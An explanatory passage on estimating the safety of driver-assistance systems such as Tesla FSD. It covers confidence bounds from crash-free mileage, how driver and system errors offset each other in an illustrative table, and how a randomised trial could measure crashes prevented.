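Owners often cite thousands of miles without a serious problem. If dangerous events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A record of *n* miles without an event therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n*.

Joshua Brown said he had driven 40,000 miles before the failure at the railway gate. For that distance, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/40,000 failures per mile, or about one every 13,000 miles. His experience up to that point was therefore compatible with a dangerous failure about once a year.

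Measuring the rate of fatal crashes takes far more miles because they are so rare. American drivers have very roughly one per 100 million miles. A system with the same rate would have a 37% chance of covering 100 million miles without a fatal crash. A system would need 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below average, and 600 million to show that its rate is less than half the average.

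Tesla's testing in Europe was much too short to show that FSD is even as safe as manual driving. Its engineers drove about 793,000 miles with FSD and had no collisions that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. The true rate could still be as high as one such collision per 264,000 miles, while manually driven Teslas in Europe have a major or minor collision about every 850,000 miles.

Tesla's customers drive far enough. In the third quarter of 2025, those with its newest hardware drove about 700 million miles in North America with FSD on. At that rate, 300 million miles takes less than six weeks. But the rule no longer applies to FSD as a whole, because people have died in crashes with it on. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, we would expect about 82 in 8.2 billion miles. If Tesla published the actual number of fatal crashes, researchers could begin comparing the two, though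 they would still have to account for differences in roads and cars.

### Counting the crashes that the system prevents

Drivers and driver-assistance systems each prevent some of the crashes the other would cause. To illustrate how these effects combine with invented numbers, suppose that people driving manually would have 50 major collisions in 100 million miles.

| With the Level 2 system on | Crashes without the other's help | Prevented | Still happen |
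|---|---|---|---|
| The system's errors | 1,000 | 985, by drivers | 15 |
| Drivers' own errors | 50 | 40, by the system | 10 |

The total is 25 collisions, half as many as with manual driving. Counting only the 985 crashes that drivers prevented would make the system seem to increase the danger greatly, while counting only the 40 that the system prevented would overstate its benefit. The 1,000 potential crashes show that the car is far from ready to drive alone. The benefit also depends on drivers catching nearly all of the system's errors. Here they miss only 1.5%, but if overreliance raised that to 4%, there would be 50 collisions and no benefit.

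Crashes that the system prevents are also hard to count. Tesla reports that emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, which suggests that FSD gets into fewer emergencies. But some emergencies with FSD may not trigger emergency braking, because it may miss an object for the same reason FSD did, or the driver may intervene before the braking activates. To show that FSD prevented a particular crash, an engineer would have to reconstruct what the driver would have done without it, which is at least as uncertain as reconstructing what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

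A randomised trial would avoid both reconstructions. Tesla could give FSD free to randomly chosen owners and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. Suppose drivers have one major collision per two million miles of manual driving, and owners with FSD use it for 30% of their miles and crash half as often on those miles. Their total crashes would fall by 15%. Each group would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tesla's American cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year, so about a month of driving by the whole fleet would be enough. Measuring deaths would take roughly 50 times as many miles, because fatal crashes are that much rarer.
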